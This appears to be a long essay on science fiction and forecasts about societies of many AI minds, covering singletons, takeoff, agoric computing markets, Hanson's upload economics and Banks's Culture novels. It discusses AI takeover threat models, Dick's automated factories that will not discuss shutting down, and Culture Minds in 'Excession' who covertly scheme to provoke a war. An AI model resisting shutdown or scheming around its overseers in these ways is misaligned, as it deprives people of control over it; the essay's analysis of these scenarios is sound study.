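# Science fiction about economies and societies of many AI minds

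## What counts as many AI minds, and what counts as influence

Much science fiction is set in societies where many machine intelligences trade, form alliances and sometimes go to war, and where no single machine has taken control. The main examples are Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987 to 2012), Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) and Hannu Rajaniemi's Quantum Thief trilogy (2010 to 2014). Some people who forecast AI development describe similar futures. They may have taken ideas from the novels, or novelists and forecasters may both have drawn on older work in economics and computing. Distinguishing these two possibilities takes some care.

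Most popular stories about AI are instead about a machine waking up. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network becomes self-aware and turns on humanity, and the plot is about whether people can stop it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also took this possibility seriously outside fiction. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint of his 1993 talk at a NASA symposium, includes large computer networks that might "wake up" among the routes to superhuman intelligence. Banks and Rajaniemi set their books long after any such event, and Stross spreads it over decades and among many parties. Machine minds are by then ordinary, and the plots can be about who owes what to whom, or who may copy whom.

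Forecasters call the outcome of a successful takeover a *singleton*, a single decision-making power that no rival can challenge. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) requires that it be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would end up under a singleton.

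The opposite is a *multipolar future*, in which many AIs, or groups using AI, share power and none can dominate the rest. The term comes from international relations. The EA Forum (2021) notes that it strictly means more than two centres of power there, though people also use it for more than one. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an AI Alignment Forum entry, defines the term more broadly still, as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition the world has always been multipolar, so it is too loose for judging a forecast.

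A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An *upload* is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an em, and Rajaniemi calls it a gogol. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

Whether a singleton or a multipolar future arrives depends heavily on *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Takeoff is slow if it lasts years or decades and fast if it lasts days or months. (Vinge gave more extreme figures of a few hundred hours for a "hard" takeoff and decades, or perhaps more than a century, for a "soft" one.) *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing one ruling AI with a population of them, argues that a singleton requires the leading AI to double its capability in much less time than its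 lead over the next competitor. If each round of improvement means training a successor for three to six months, a leader six months ahead completes one or two rounds before its rival starts, and the gap then stays constant as long as both improve at the same rate. Even a leader that could beat any one rival may lose to several of them together. The essay compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where weaker players gang up on whoever is ahead.

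### Three arrangements of many minds

"Many" can mean a handful of AIs, few enough to model directly with game theory, or a population so large that only the tools of economics and evolution apply. The minds' goals matter more than their number, and people often confuse three arrangements of those goals that have little in common.

In *Accelerando* the minds compete and want different things. Stross's companies turn into living species, and the inner solar system falls to the Vile Offspring, alien posthuman intelligences. Posthuman minds deal with one another through Economics 2.0, a system of exchange in which unmodified humans cannot take part. Nobody designed this result or could veto it. Many forecasters fear a world like this even more than a singleton, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes the mechanism behind that fear. An AI that spends some of its resources on helping humans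 grows more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, so even a population that starts out well disposed toward humans may drift, or lose ground to harsher rivals.

The Minds of Banks's Culture, the superintelligent AIs that run its ships and habitats, mostly cooperate. They differ in temperament and quarrel over policy, but they hold broadly the same values. Bostrom allowed that a singleton might form without a conqueror, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same values, and he said it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents. By that description, the Culture looks rather like a singleton with many members. It does not meet his full definition, because he excluded any order with independent powers within reach, and the Culture shares the galaxy with other civilisations able to fight it. Anyone who cites the Culture as an example of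 many AIs getting along has therefore chosen a case in which Banks settled the hard part, agreement on aims, before the story began.

In Rajaniemi's trilogy, a handful of Founders rule the Sobornost, one of its great powers, through enormous numbers of copies of themselves. A headcount is nearly meaningless here, since a billion copies that want the same thing amount to one party in a negotiation. But copies could come to want different things, and *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, on the website Gwern.net, finds Rajaniemi's answer to this problem in the Founders' passwords. Each Founder proves his or her identity by recalling the memory that fixed what he or she wants, because the others can trust anyone who wants the same unchanging thing. This means that none of them may change. The trilogy also contains competition, since its overall story is a contest between rival powers.

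### Four tests of influence

Resemblance is weak evidence that one writer influenced another, and it has misled historians of ideas. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, recounts a dispute over the sources of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek compared its articles with the bills of rights of American states and concluded that the Americans were the source. Émile Boutmy replied that the French Enlightenment, above all Rousseau, was as important a source. Both men relied on comparing texts, and later research found that the Declaration was full of compromises and had many origins.

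Carvalho also reports the historian Quentin Skinner's 1969 conditions for showing that one writer influenced another. First, the later writer must have studied the earlier one, and their doctrines must really be alike. Second, the later writer could not have found the idea in anybody else. Third, the later writer could not have reached it independently. Hardly any claims of influence meet all three, and Skinner thought that even Hobbes's supposed influence on Locke failed the first two. Carvalho considers one case safe. At least 245 of the 526 articles in Catherine the Great's legal *Instruction* of 1767 come from Montesquieu, and two years earlier she had admitted to the philosopher d'Alembert that she was plundering him.

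Novels and forecasts rarely offer anything so clear, and four questions looser than Skinner's suit them better.

Publication dates can rule out influence but cannot establish it. Hanson's web page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, from about 1998, lists an essay on uploads that he published in 1994. He published it sixteen years before *The Quantum Thief*, so he did not get the idea from that novel.

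*What do forecasters say they read?* An admission like Catherine's is the best evidence available. Silence is harder to interpret because academics have a motive for it. Hanson suggests that they avoid the distant future so that nobody mistakes them for the careless dreamers who do most of the talking about it. Citing a space opera could make that mistake more likely. Enthusiasm can mislead too, since a person may love a novel without taking any ideas from it.

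An invented word or unusual institution that also appears in an earlier story is a good sign of influence. The idea that many AIs will trade with one another is a much weaker sign, because it is too general to trace to any one source.

*Would the forecast probably exist without the book?* This is Skinner's hardest condition, softened by "probably". There are usually other routes to the same idea. In the 1980s computer scientists were already proposing agoric systems, in which programs trade resources in a market. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* observes that the single-AI view predominated when OpenAI was clearly years ahead of its competitors, and that more people began to argue for many AIs once several laboratories were roughly level. A forecaster could therefore have arrived at a multipolar forecast by following industry news.

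A likeness between two sets of ideas proves very little about influence without some point of contact, as a dispute close to this subject shows. Stross has claimed that Western transhumanism, the movement for extending human abilities and lifespans by technology, descends from Russian Cosmism, whose founder Nikolai Fyodorov taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect the dead. The two do look alike, and Cosmism came first. But the *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* objects that hardly any of Fyodorov's work existed in translation in the relevant decades, that his major work appeared only in 1990, and that there is no trace of him in the books of Robert Ettinger, who invented cryonics.

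### What a novel is worth as evidence

Whether a novel influenced a forecaster is a historical question, separate from whether forecasters *should* learn from novels. The standard warning against learning from them comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He warned against relying on *fictional evidence*, which means treating a story as if it were an observation of what would happen. Yudkowsky coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, and made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

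A forecaster can spread belief over several outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Characters may be ignorant, but the author has to decide every fact the plot depends on. The story therefore accumulates details, which a short title makes look like a single idea. A novel has thousands of details, and even ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all coming true.

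He makes a related point by measuring evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. A scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might need 100 bits to single it out from all the alternatives. The first 98 would bring the odds to about one to four, and a few more would make it nearly certain. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits, nearly all the evidence the scenario needs.

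Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat a film as history from another planet much like Earth, though few take it for prophecy. He caught himself doing the same with a novel in an argument about brain-computer interfaces. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology of anyone but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the injuries of a fictional character. He still gives a little weight to Vinge's decision to write Tunç that way, because it is a real fact about Vinge, though it may have had nothing to do with Vinge's best forecast.

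How much weight to give a novel depends on what the novelist knows, and Hanson credits writers of hard science fiction, the kind that tries to remain realistic, only with knowing the natural sciences. They belong to a loose community that works out starships and computer networks carefully but combines them with "laughable economic assumptions", because few of its members know much social science. He thinks economists don't help either, since they project aggregate growth and ignore particular technologies. A novelist can, for example, fill a city with robots without deciding whether they are raising or lowering wages. In Hanson's 1998 growth model, intelligent machines at first raise human wages by making workers more productive, and later can lower them by replacing workers.

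Hanson's page names no novel, so a critic has to show that the charge applies to each book. The charge is more serious against stories about many AIs than against stories about one, because the economy is much of the subject in a society of trading minds. A story about a lone machine waking up can leave the economy in the background.

Readers also need characters they can follow, which makes superhuman characters hard to write. In the 1960s Vinge sold the magazine editor John W. Campbell "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. The obvious sequel would have followed the first amplified human. Vinge never wrote it, but he tried something similar, and according to the recollection reprinted in GreaterWrong's *Vinge's Law*, Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that superhuman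 characters, both amplified people and machines, should be kept offstage, disguised, or shown in childhood. An author can cheat a little, for instance by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, but this makes the character's thinking seem faster and not much deeper.

James Wallace Harris, in Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), thinks the rule is silly. Campbell had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and many other stories of superhuman intelligence, and a writer can show what a greater mind perceives and does without reproducing its thoughts. Such stories exist, but the ones Harris finds believable involve modest improvements, such as people who need less sleep, and he calls Arthur C. Clarke's transformed humans almost impossible to imagine. He comes close to conceding Campbell's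 point for minds very different from ours.

Novelists who want machine minds as characters tend to limit how powerful those minds can be. Vinge's later Zones of Thought novels take place in a galaxy where the maximum possible intelligence depends on location. In Rajaniemi's fiction, the rival powers ban "dragons", minds that have sacrificed every human value to the pursuit of growth, and build everything from human-like minds or ordinary software. A limit lets readers understand the characters and keeps any one of them from overpowering the rest, which leaves several rivals of similar strength who can bargain with and betray one another. A singleton that has already won gives a novelist much less to write about. Fiction set after the arrival of superhuman machines would therefore lean towards multipolar futures even if the real chance of one were small, so the number of such novels is poor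 evidence that the future will resemble them.

On the other hand, a novelist has to fill in details that a forecaster can leave blank. A forecaster may simply assume that copied minds will cooperate. Rajaniemi was writing about a thief, so he had to decide how a mind proves who it is in a world where thieves can copy cryptographic keys and extract passwords from memory. His Founders rely on their fixed desires. The zoku, a rival power descended from clans of online gamers, rely on quantum states that nobody can copy, but in exchange they slowly become appendages of the group. In these books, security, personal identity and politics are one problem, which a reader of separate papers on each could easily miss.

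Vinge believed that hard science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the concrete impact of superhuman AI, because they tried to write specific stories about what technology might do and kept running into what he called an opaque wall across the future. These failures are the most useful part of the exercise. A coherent story shows fairly little, since its author controls every event and can leave out the awkward ones. But if an able writer, free to invent almost anything, cannot explain who gets paid or why the strong keep their bargains with the weak, then a forecast that rests on the same arrangement probably has the same gap.

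## Automated factories, computational markets and uploaded workers, 1955 to 1996

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", published in *Galaxy* magazine in November 1955, fifty years before *Accelerando*, is an early story about many machines sharing out a planet. During a global war, a research institute sets up a network of automatic factories to keep people supplied. Five years later, the war is over and the knowledge of how to control the network has been lost. Nobody gets paid, and driverless trucks keep delivering food and razor blades whether or not anyone wants them, while the factories use up the remaining minerals. Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* reproduces the text.

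The factories are supposed to shut down once their output merely duplicates what people make for themselves. But the network controls the machinery, so people can't make anything for it to duplicate. When three men smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. They then reject the milk as "thoroughly pizzled", a nonsense phrase, and the network sends a robot to find out what it means, but the robot won't discuss shutting down.

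So the men try to start a war between the factories. Each factory has its own territory, and machines from different factories normally ignore one another. The men learn from the settlements' back orders that Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten, so they pile up surgical tools, magnets and switch parts at a spot equally far from both. Pittsburgh's carts get there first, Detroit's machines ram them, and soon both factories bring up guns and line up allies. Deliveries to humans stop. Thirteen months later the factories have wrecked each other, and the settlements, now farming with handmade tools, have sunk into semibarbarism. One buried level of the Kansas City factory is still running. It fires out capsules of microscopic machinery, which begin building miniature factories wherever they land.

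The earlier peace lasted because each factory could find enough ore in its own territory, not because the factories had an agreement. Detroit may well have had plenty of something that Pittsburgh lacked, but Dick gave the factories no way to trade, which is a little odd since they could recruit allies. A shortage in a shared border area therefore led straight to fighting.

Dick's own question, he recalled in a 1976 note reprinted by Philip K. Dick Fans, was whether fully automated factories might develop the survival instinct of living things. Later technologists remembered "Autofac" for its self-copying machines. Srinivasan (2001), in *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, quotes a glossary by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg that cites the story as an early treatment of the von Neumann machine, a device that builds copies of itself from its surroundings. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle mention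 it for the same reason in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their technical review of the field. Sandberg's entry suggests that Dick had the idea before the mathematician John von Neumann, but Srinivasan points out that von Neumann began his theory in 1952, had already published parts of it, and was an author Dick read. People who thought about future technology knew the story, and a recent AI scenario is named after it, but this is poor evidence that anyone learned from Dick to expect rival machine economies.

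The robots in Rudy Rucker's novel *Software* (1982) have their own political conflicts. In Rucker's timeline for the series, published in *Notes for FREEWARE*, a robot called Ralph and twelve others go free on the Moon in 1995, Ralph revolts in 2001, and the events of *Software* take place in 2020. By then, according to HiLobrow's *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)* (2026), social divisions have ended any hope of unity among the robots, even with humans more than 200,000 miles away. The cause, according to the blurb on Margins, is a plan to join the robots into one "giant, melded consciousness". Some of the smaller robots, which Rucker calls little boppers, object to it.

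Rucker's robots are thus fighting over whether to become a singleton. It's hard to see how payment could settle the dispute, since a robot that has merged no longer exists to spend the money. Neither side wins in the long run, because in Rucker's timeline humans retake the robots' city in 2022 and the boppers are extinct by 2031.

The minds in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the first of the Zones of Thought novels, are far more powerful, and peace among its civilisations depends on laws of physics that vary across the galaxy. Near the centre, thought is barely possible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes superhuman. Further out is the Beyond, where starfaring species trade with one another and use clever but limited automation. Superintelligences, called Powers, can exist only in the outermost region, the Transcend. A Power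 can't move into the Beyond and rule it, because its mind would not work there, so the traders need neither a treaty with the Powers nor a way to defeat one.

The plot begins when this protection fails. Human researchers wake an ancient hostile Power, the Blight, which kills another Power and then extends its control into the Beyond through captured people and machines. No coalition of rivals stops it. The heroes finally release a device that pushes the Slow Zone outwards over the Blight and a great many innocent civilisations. Vinge had found no political or economic arrangement that would contain the Blight, so he relied on invented physics both to set up his world of many powers and to rescue it, which a forecaster cannot do.

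### Programs that pay rent

Outside fiction, Mark S. Miller and K. Eric Drexler published three papers in 1988 that worked out in some detail the kind of exchange Dick's factories lacked. Miller worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Drexler, better known for his work on nanotechnology, was then at MIT's AI laboratory. The main paper, *Markets and Computation*, gave agoric systems their name, from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. Agoric, a software company that Miller later co-founded, keeps all three papers online.

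Auctions for computer time predate Miller and Drexler's idea of having programs do the bidding. CommerceNet, relying on a University of Florida survey, traces them to the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland, who auctioned slots on a shared machine in 1968.

Miller and Drexler were dissatisfied with how operating systems shared resources. A common method, the round-robin scheduler, gives every running process an equal turn. If two programs each have half of a processor's time and one splits into nine processes, the other's share drops to a tenth. Miller and Drexler compared this to a common pasture, which each herder has reason to overgraze.

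Their alternative starts with property rights. The system must prevent any program from reading or altering another's contents. A program can contact another only if it created that program or was given a reference to it, either by its own creator or in a message from a program that already had one. Processor time and memory also have owners, and no program can use them without the owner's consent.

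The owners then charge for use. Each program passes its costs on to the program it serves, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, until the bill reaches the person who asked for the work. If that person also owns the computer, the money returns to them and serves only to keep accounts.

Drexler and Miller describe an auction for processor time in the companion paper *Incentive Engineering* (1988). Programs place bids, and an unsuccessful bid can rise automatically until it wins. An urgent job can therefore run before an overnight backup, but the backup still runs eventually.

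Programs pay rent for the memory they occupy, and the system evicts any that can't pay. A program that needs another kept in memory pays it a retainer. Charging rent also helps clear out abandoned software. Two abandoned programs on machines with different owners may refer to each other, so that each appears to be still in use. Since the pair receives no money from outside, both eventually run out and are evicted.

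Once these markets are working, prices can guide decisions that a programmer would otherwise have to fix in advance. One of Miller and Drexler's examples is whether to store an answer or recompute it each time. A program should store it if the storage costs less than the rate of requests multiplied by the cost of recomputing. Suppose 20 requests arrive each hour and each calculation costs 3 units. Storage then saves 60 units an hour, so the program should keep the answer while rent is below 60. If demand from other programs pushes the rent to 70, it should delete the answer, and it can do so without any information about which programs need the space or why.

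That argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Miller and Drexler quote repeatedly. Hayek held that no planner can gather everything the members of an economy know, but prices let each person act on a summary of it. Miller and Drexler thought the same was becoming true of large computer networks. They didn't want everything to be traded, though, because bargaining and accounting use resources. They expected small programs to do better by grouping into something like firms, forming "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

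Miller and Drexler had some evidence that simple programs could trade effectively. In laboratory auctions, people who could only bid and accept soon arrived at the prices that economic theory predicts, and the researcher Spencer Star had found that software traders with simple rules were comparably efficient. Others followed up the idea. *Robot Markets*, a bibliography at Princeton, lists a 1992 article by Carl Waldspurger and colleagues on Spawn, a "distributed computational economy". Miller and Drexler also hoped that markets would help to produce AI. Their 1988 paper *Comparative Ecology* compared markets with biological ecosystems and with EURISKO, an AI program that revised its own rules, as ways to evolve systems more capable than anyone could design directly.

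The design works only if something prevents theft. Human law can punish a thief afterwards, but Miller and Drexler's operating system or programming language makes theft impossible, which they counted among the advantages of computers over societies. The guarantee is weaker on a network of machines with different owners, because they knew of no secure way for two machines that distrust each other to exchange money without a bank that both trust. In Dick's story, somebody would have had to set up that bank before the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories ran short of tungsten. Anyone who forecasts peaceful trade among many AIs needs to explain who would run the equivalent of the bank and why the strongest trader couldn't take it over.

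They also assumed that the programs' own welfare didn't matter. They saw no moral case for the freedom or dignity of simple programs, and noted that a computer can add copies of a specialised program almost instantly and cut them back "without human anguish". Six years later Robin Hanson asked what would happen if the copies were people.

### What a copied lawyer earns

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggests that designing intelligence from scratch may be so difficult that people learn to copy a brain first. Copying would require a good model of each small part, such as a cell or synapse, and a map of how the parts connect, but not an understanding of how the whole brain thinks. Hanson compares it to moving a program to a new type of computer without knowing how the program works.

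An upload can be copied as easily as any other file, and the copy starts with the original's skills. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends mainly on what it could earn. If wages are high enough, the copy could start out in debt for its own hardware and still be glad to exist.

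Hanson gives no wage figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose 1,000 contract lawyers each earn 100 units a year, running an upload costs 10 units a year, and clients always spend a total of 100,000 units a year on contracts. A new copy has 90 units left after covering its running costs, so somebody will want to make one. With 2,000 lawyers the wage falls to 50, and with 5,000 it falls to 20, which still leaves each copy with 10 units. Copying stops at about 10,000 lawyers, when the wage has fallen to 10 and another copy would only break even. If clients spent more, the trade would support more lawyers, but the wage would still fall to 10. If each copy also had to repay 2 units a year on a loan for its hardware, copying would stop when the wage fell to 12.

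Only a few lawyers need to be willing to be copied many times. Most uploads might find mass copying repellent, but they would lose their work to copies of those who didn't.

The example merges two limits that Hanson keeps apart, the lowest wage that any capable upload will accept and the cost of survival. Copying first stops at the lowest accepted wage, which might be 25 even if survival costs only 10. He expects that wage to fall, because uploads who accept less make more copies, and lenders looking for safe borrowers will seek them out. Copies of a few people with unusual values could make up most of a profession very quickly, whereas ordinary evolution takes many generations to change what people want.

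Even so, Hanson does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. An upload that works better after a rest would keep resting, since a lineage that cut useful leisure would earn less and have less to spend on new copies. Spending that does nothing for long-run productivity would disappear. His prediction is a little less grim than "wages fall to subsistence" suggests, though uploads would still lose much of what people enjoy now.

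The argument depends on competition. In a footnote Hanson says there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages up, and he notes that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make. In the example above, clients spend 100,000 units however many lawyers there are, so a single family that controlled the trade would do best with as few copies as could do the work, since extra copies would add to its running costs and bring in nothing. The same technology leads to mass poverty or to a rich monopoly depending on whether copies of one person compete with each other. Hanson thought some families would be very loyal while others fought constantly.

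In Hanson's scenario, wages fall for ordinary people as well as for uploads, but total wealth rises, and much of the gain can go to whoever lends uploads the money for their hardware. People with shares in those lenders could stop working and still get richer, while people with only their labour to sell would need tax-funded help. Hanson thinks taxing uploads and copies is better than banning them, but he concedes that governments often fail to find deals that leave everyone better off.

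Hanson also considers whether uploads might refuse to repay their debts and seize everything. He answers that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but don't, partly because they live among tall people and partly because blond people might be next. He concludes that the safest course is to let uploads live, trade and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else, and he warns against treating them as property. The comparison with short people is weaker than he suggests, because short people don't think hundreds of times faster than tall people or double their numbers in a week, and Hanson himself says that some uploads might seem like gods beside others. He also admits that sharply separated classes have often rebelled, and workers living on almost nothing at enormous speed could easily become such a class.

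AI programs now draft contracts, but nobody has uploaded a person, so the inventions have so far come in the opposite order from his. His wage argument still applies, because it requires only workers that are cheap to copy. Its conclusion is harsher in one respect, since an AI system with no minimum standard of living would accept any wage, and its price can therefore fall directly to its running cost.

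### The extropians

Hanson's article first appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More and Tom Bell founded in California in 1988. Its readers, who called themselves extropians, hoped that technology would extend human life and intelligence without limit, and most of them distrusted central planning. The movement's stated principles included "spontaneous order", Hayek's phrase for order that nobody designs. *Markets and Computation* also uses the phrase as a section heading. From the early 1990s, the extropians held much of their discussion on an email list.

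The acknowledgments to *If Uploads Come First* show that by 1994 Hanson had discussed related questions with Miller, the co-inventor of agoric systems, and had received comments on a draft from Vinge, a leading novelist of superhuman intelligence. Hanson also thanks More, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, both later known for their work on digital money, for comments on the draft. Merkle is among the others he thanks for earlier discussions, many of which he says took place on the extropians' list.

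The acknowledgments don't show that Vinge belonged to the list, since Hanson could have sent him the draft privately. They also come too late to explain *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which Vinge had published two years earlier. The novelists David Brin and Damien Broderick contributed to a later debate about Vinge's idea of the singularity, as did Hanson, More, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, whose glossary had included "Autofac".

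Hanson refers readers to Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991) for a fictional account of taking a brain apart and modelling it. For his argument about wages and values, he cites economics, including Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart's 1990 article "Malthusian Selection of Preferences". The novel may have made uploading easier to picture, but Hanson would probably have reached the same conclusion without it.

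The agoric papers spread in a less orderly way. In May 1993 somebody in an online discussion of network simulations could remember only that the paper was called "Aghoric something or other". Johnson (1993), in *Re: TECH: simulations across a network*, supplied the correct reference and called the volume a great book, though he thought it cost about $110. People could evidently pick up the idea without having read the paper, so its influence on a novelist is hard to trace unless the novelist also borrows the terminology, as Stross did with an agoric city government in *Accelerando*.

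*Extropy* and the agoric papers cannot account for every fictional society of machines. Banks published his first Culture novel in 1987, a year before they appeared, and his machines do not use money.

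## Iain M. Banks's Culture: machine Minds without money, 1987 to 2012

Banks had been imagining the Culture since at least the 1970s. In 2010 he told Jude Roberts (2014), who was writing a doctoral thesis on the novels, how the idea began. He was planning *Use of Weapons* and wanted its hero, a superb soldier named Zakalwe, to fight for the good guys, so he needed an employer that was mostly virtuous but would hire such a man for its dirty work. He was also reacting against the science fiction of the time, finding British work miserable and American work too right-wing. He described the result as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". He read Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, an early book on machine intelligence, a year or two after it came out and was impressed, but he couldn't recall getting any new ideas from it.

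In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks writes that seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture about nine thousand years before the stories, as a loose federation of ships and space habitats. It has some thirty trillion people and shares the galaxy with a few dozen other major civilisations. Damnjanović (2023) lists it among the Involved, Banks's name for civilisations advanced enough to take part in galactic politics. Each starship has a Mind running it, as do many of the large habitats. Drones, robots of roughly human intelligence, live among the humans.

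### Enough matter, and few enough people

In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first of the novels, the Culture regards money as "a crude, over-complicated and inefficient form of rationing". Rationing is pointless when nothing is scarce, and Banks's arithmetic suggested that very little would be. Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity. He calculated that the Earth's mass in matter would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area and eventual room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they could house 75 trillion people, two and a half times the Culture's population. He admitted that no material we can realistically imagine would hold such a ring together. Energy is just as plentiful, some of it from an invented source called the Grid, and machines too simple to be conscious do the factory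 work.

The sum also depends on how fast the population grows. Changing sex is easy, so everyone can bear children. By custom each person bears one in a life of nearly four centuries, and the population rises slowly. If it doubled every century, people would fill those 1,500 Orbitals in about 130 years, and after a thousand years the Culture would need room for a thousand times its present population. Hanson's uploads could double in a week. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a deliberately hostile reading of the series posted online, asks why no citizen has raised an army of clones to share the citizen's beliefs, and concludes that somebody must be preventing it. Banks mentions only the custom. The Minds also build new Minds, and his essay sets no limit on how many.

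Some things stay scarce even when matter is plentiful. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the inhabitants of an Orbital all want to attend the premiere of a new work by a famous composer. They could have a perfect simulation at home, but they want to be there, and the stadium has limited seats, so they begin trading favours for tickets. People invite guests they can't stand to dinner, or even agree to go camping with them, and the Orbital's Mind remarks with some delight that they have reinvented money. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs suspects that no society can get rid of scarcity altogether.

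Even a society with plenty of everything has to decide what to build. Banks believed that a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral than a market, a view he knew was unfashionable in 1994. He saw the market as a kind of blind evolution that tries everything and has no way to distinguish unused matter from suffering people. He thought real planned economies had always lacked the continual involvement of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals.

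Hayek raised a different objection, about what a planner can know. Banks doesn't address it, but his Minds suggest a fair answer for a single Orbital. The Mind at its hub runs the factories and the transport, and everybody carries a terminal to ask it for things, so it doesn't need prices to find out what they want. Banks has much less to offer on dealings between Minds. His essay gives no rule for deciding which of two ships gets a dust cloud they both want. He can do without one because matter is so plentiful that one of the ships can find another cloud.

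The Culture has many Minds, but they barely compete for resources, whereas Miller and Drexler's programs bid for processor time because there isn't enough of it. Readers can therefore learn very little from the Culture about how AIs would share scarce chips or electricity.

### Why nobody can besiege a starship

Banks had a theory of how such a society would arise, which he summed up as "socialism within, anarchy without". A government on a planet can surround a rebellious town and starve it out. A ship or habitat in deep space has to be nearly self-sufficient to survive, so a siege achieves little. The government could blow it up, since life-support systems are fragile, but would then lose whatever the inhabitants were producing. It could destroy a few as a warning, but Banks argued that if a large population contains a hundred rebels and the government kills them all, there will be two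 or three hundred more by the end of the day. Sooner or later a breakaway succeeds. The people aboard each ship, meanwhile, depend on one another for their lives and learn to share.

The largest ships, called General Systems Vehicles, are extremely self-sufficient. Each carries millions of people, can do at least as much as a large state, and holds everything the Culture knows.

This argument is weaker for machines than for people. Banks says his reasoning about rebellion comes from human nature. A ruler who wanted a ship's metal more than its inhabitants' work would also lose little by destroying it. Banks adds that the forces of repression have to win every time, while their opponents need to win only once. That holds as long as no victory is permanent, but Bostrom's singleton can by definition prevent any later challenge, so rebels who lost to it once could not try again.

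### Votes, a committee and a stolen fleet

In principle, the Culture decides things by referendum. Anyone can propose a vote on anything, every human or machine affected by the result has one vote, and the local Mind usually carries out the decision. Voters decide less aboard ships, though Banks says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests want a detour to see a supernova.

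The Culture's most serious vote was on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire bent on conquest. Ships and habitats voted separately. The minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Centuries later, millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals have still not fully rejoined. Few human minorities can split off this way, because they can't take their land and industry with them.

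The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties and find sarcastic articles about themselves on the network. A murderer gets a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again.

*Excession* (1996) is Banks's fullest account of Minds dealing with one another, and they rarely decide things by vote. A black sphere, apparently older than the universe, appears on the edge of Culture space and resists every probe. An informal, unelected group of Minds known as the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the response.

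Banks tells much of the story through the messages that ships send one another. Each has a header with routing codes, a time, and the names of the sender and recipient, and the reader has to notice who has been left out. After a message goes to the whole group, two members who don't trust the rest may exchange a private one. The form suits characters who are supposed to be far cleverer than their author, because it lets Banks show their jokes, manners and conclusions without reproducing how they think, a problem Vinge had been unable to solve. The drawback is that the Minds often come across as very witty diplomats.

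Some members of the Gang also want a war with the Affront, an expanding species that torments its subject peoples and its own females and young males for pleasure. The Culture has so far tolerated the Affront, but these Minds believe they have a moral duty to stop them and need an excuse to fight. They use the sphere as bait and, with the help of a Culture ship called the *Attitude Adjuster*, arrange for the Affront to capture a store of mothballed Culture warships. Two other ships, the *Serious Callers Only* and the *Shoot Them Later*, grow suspicious and start sharing what they know.

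The Gang also calls on the *Sleeper Service*, an enormous ship that has nominally left the Culture. Minds bargain without money, and in return for its help the ship asks that a particular man come aboard and try to make peace with the lover he wronged forty years before. It then surprises nearly everyone by producing 80,000 warships. The sphere sends out a wave of destructive energy and stops only when the *Sleeper Service* transmits a complete copy of its own mind into the sphere. Then the sphere vanishes and the war peters out.

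The conspirators needed a seat on the committee, a head start on the information, and one ship in the right place, but not a majority. Scarcity also mattered, because there is only one sphere. It is a bridge between universes, and Banks had written two years earlier that anyone who could keep moving to younger universes would have real immortality. Once there was something the Minds couldn't all have, some of them schemed like any other great powers. Banks later compared their behaviour to that of barbarian kings who hear there is gold in the hills.

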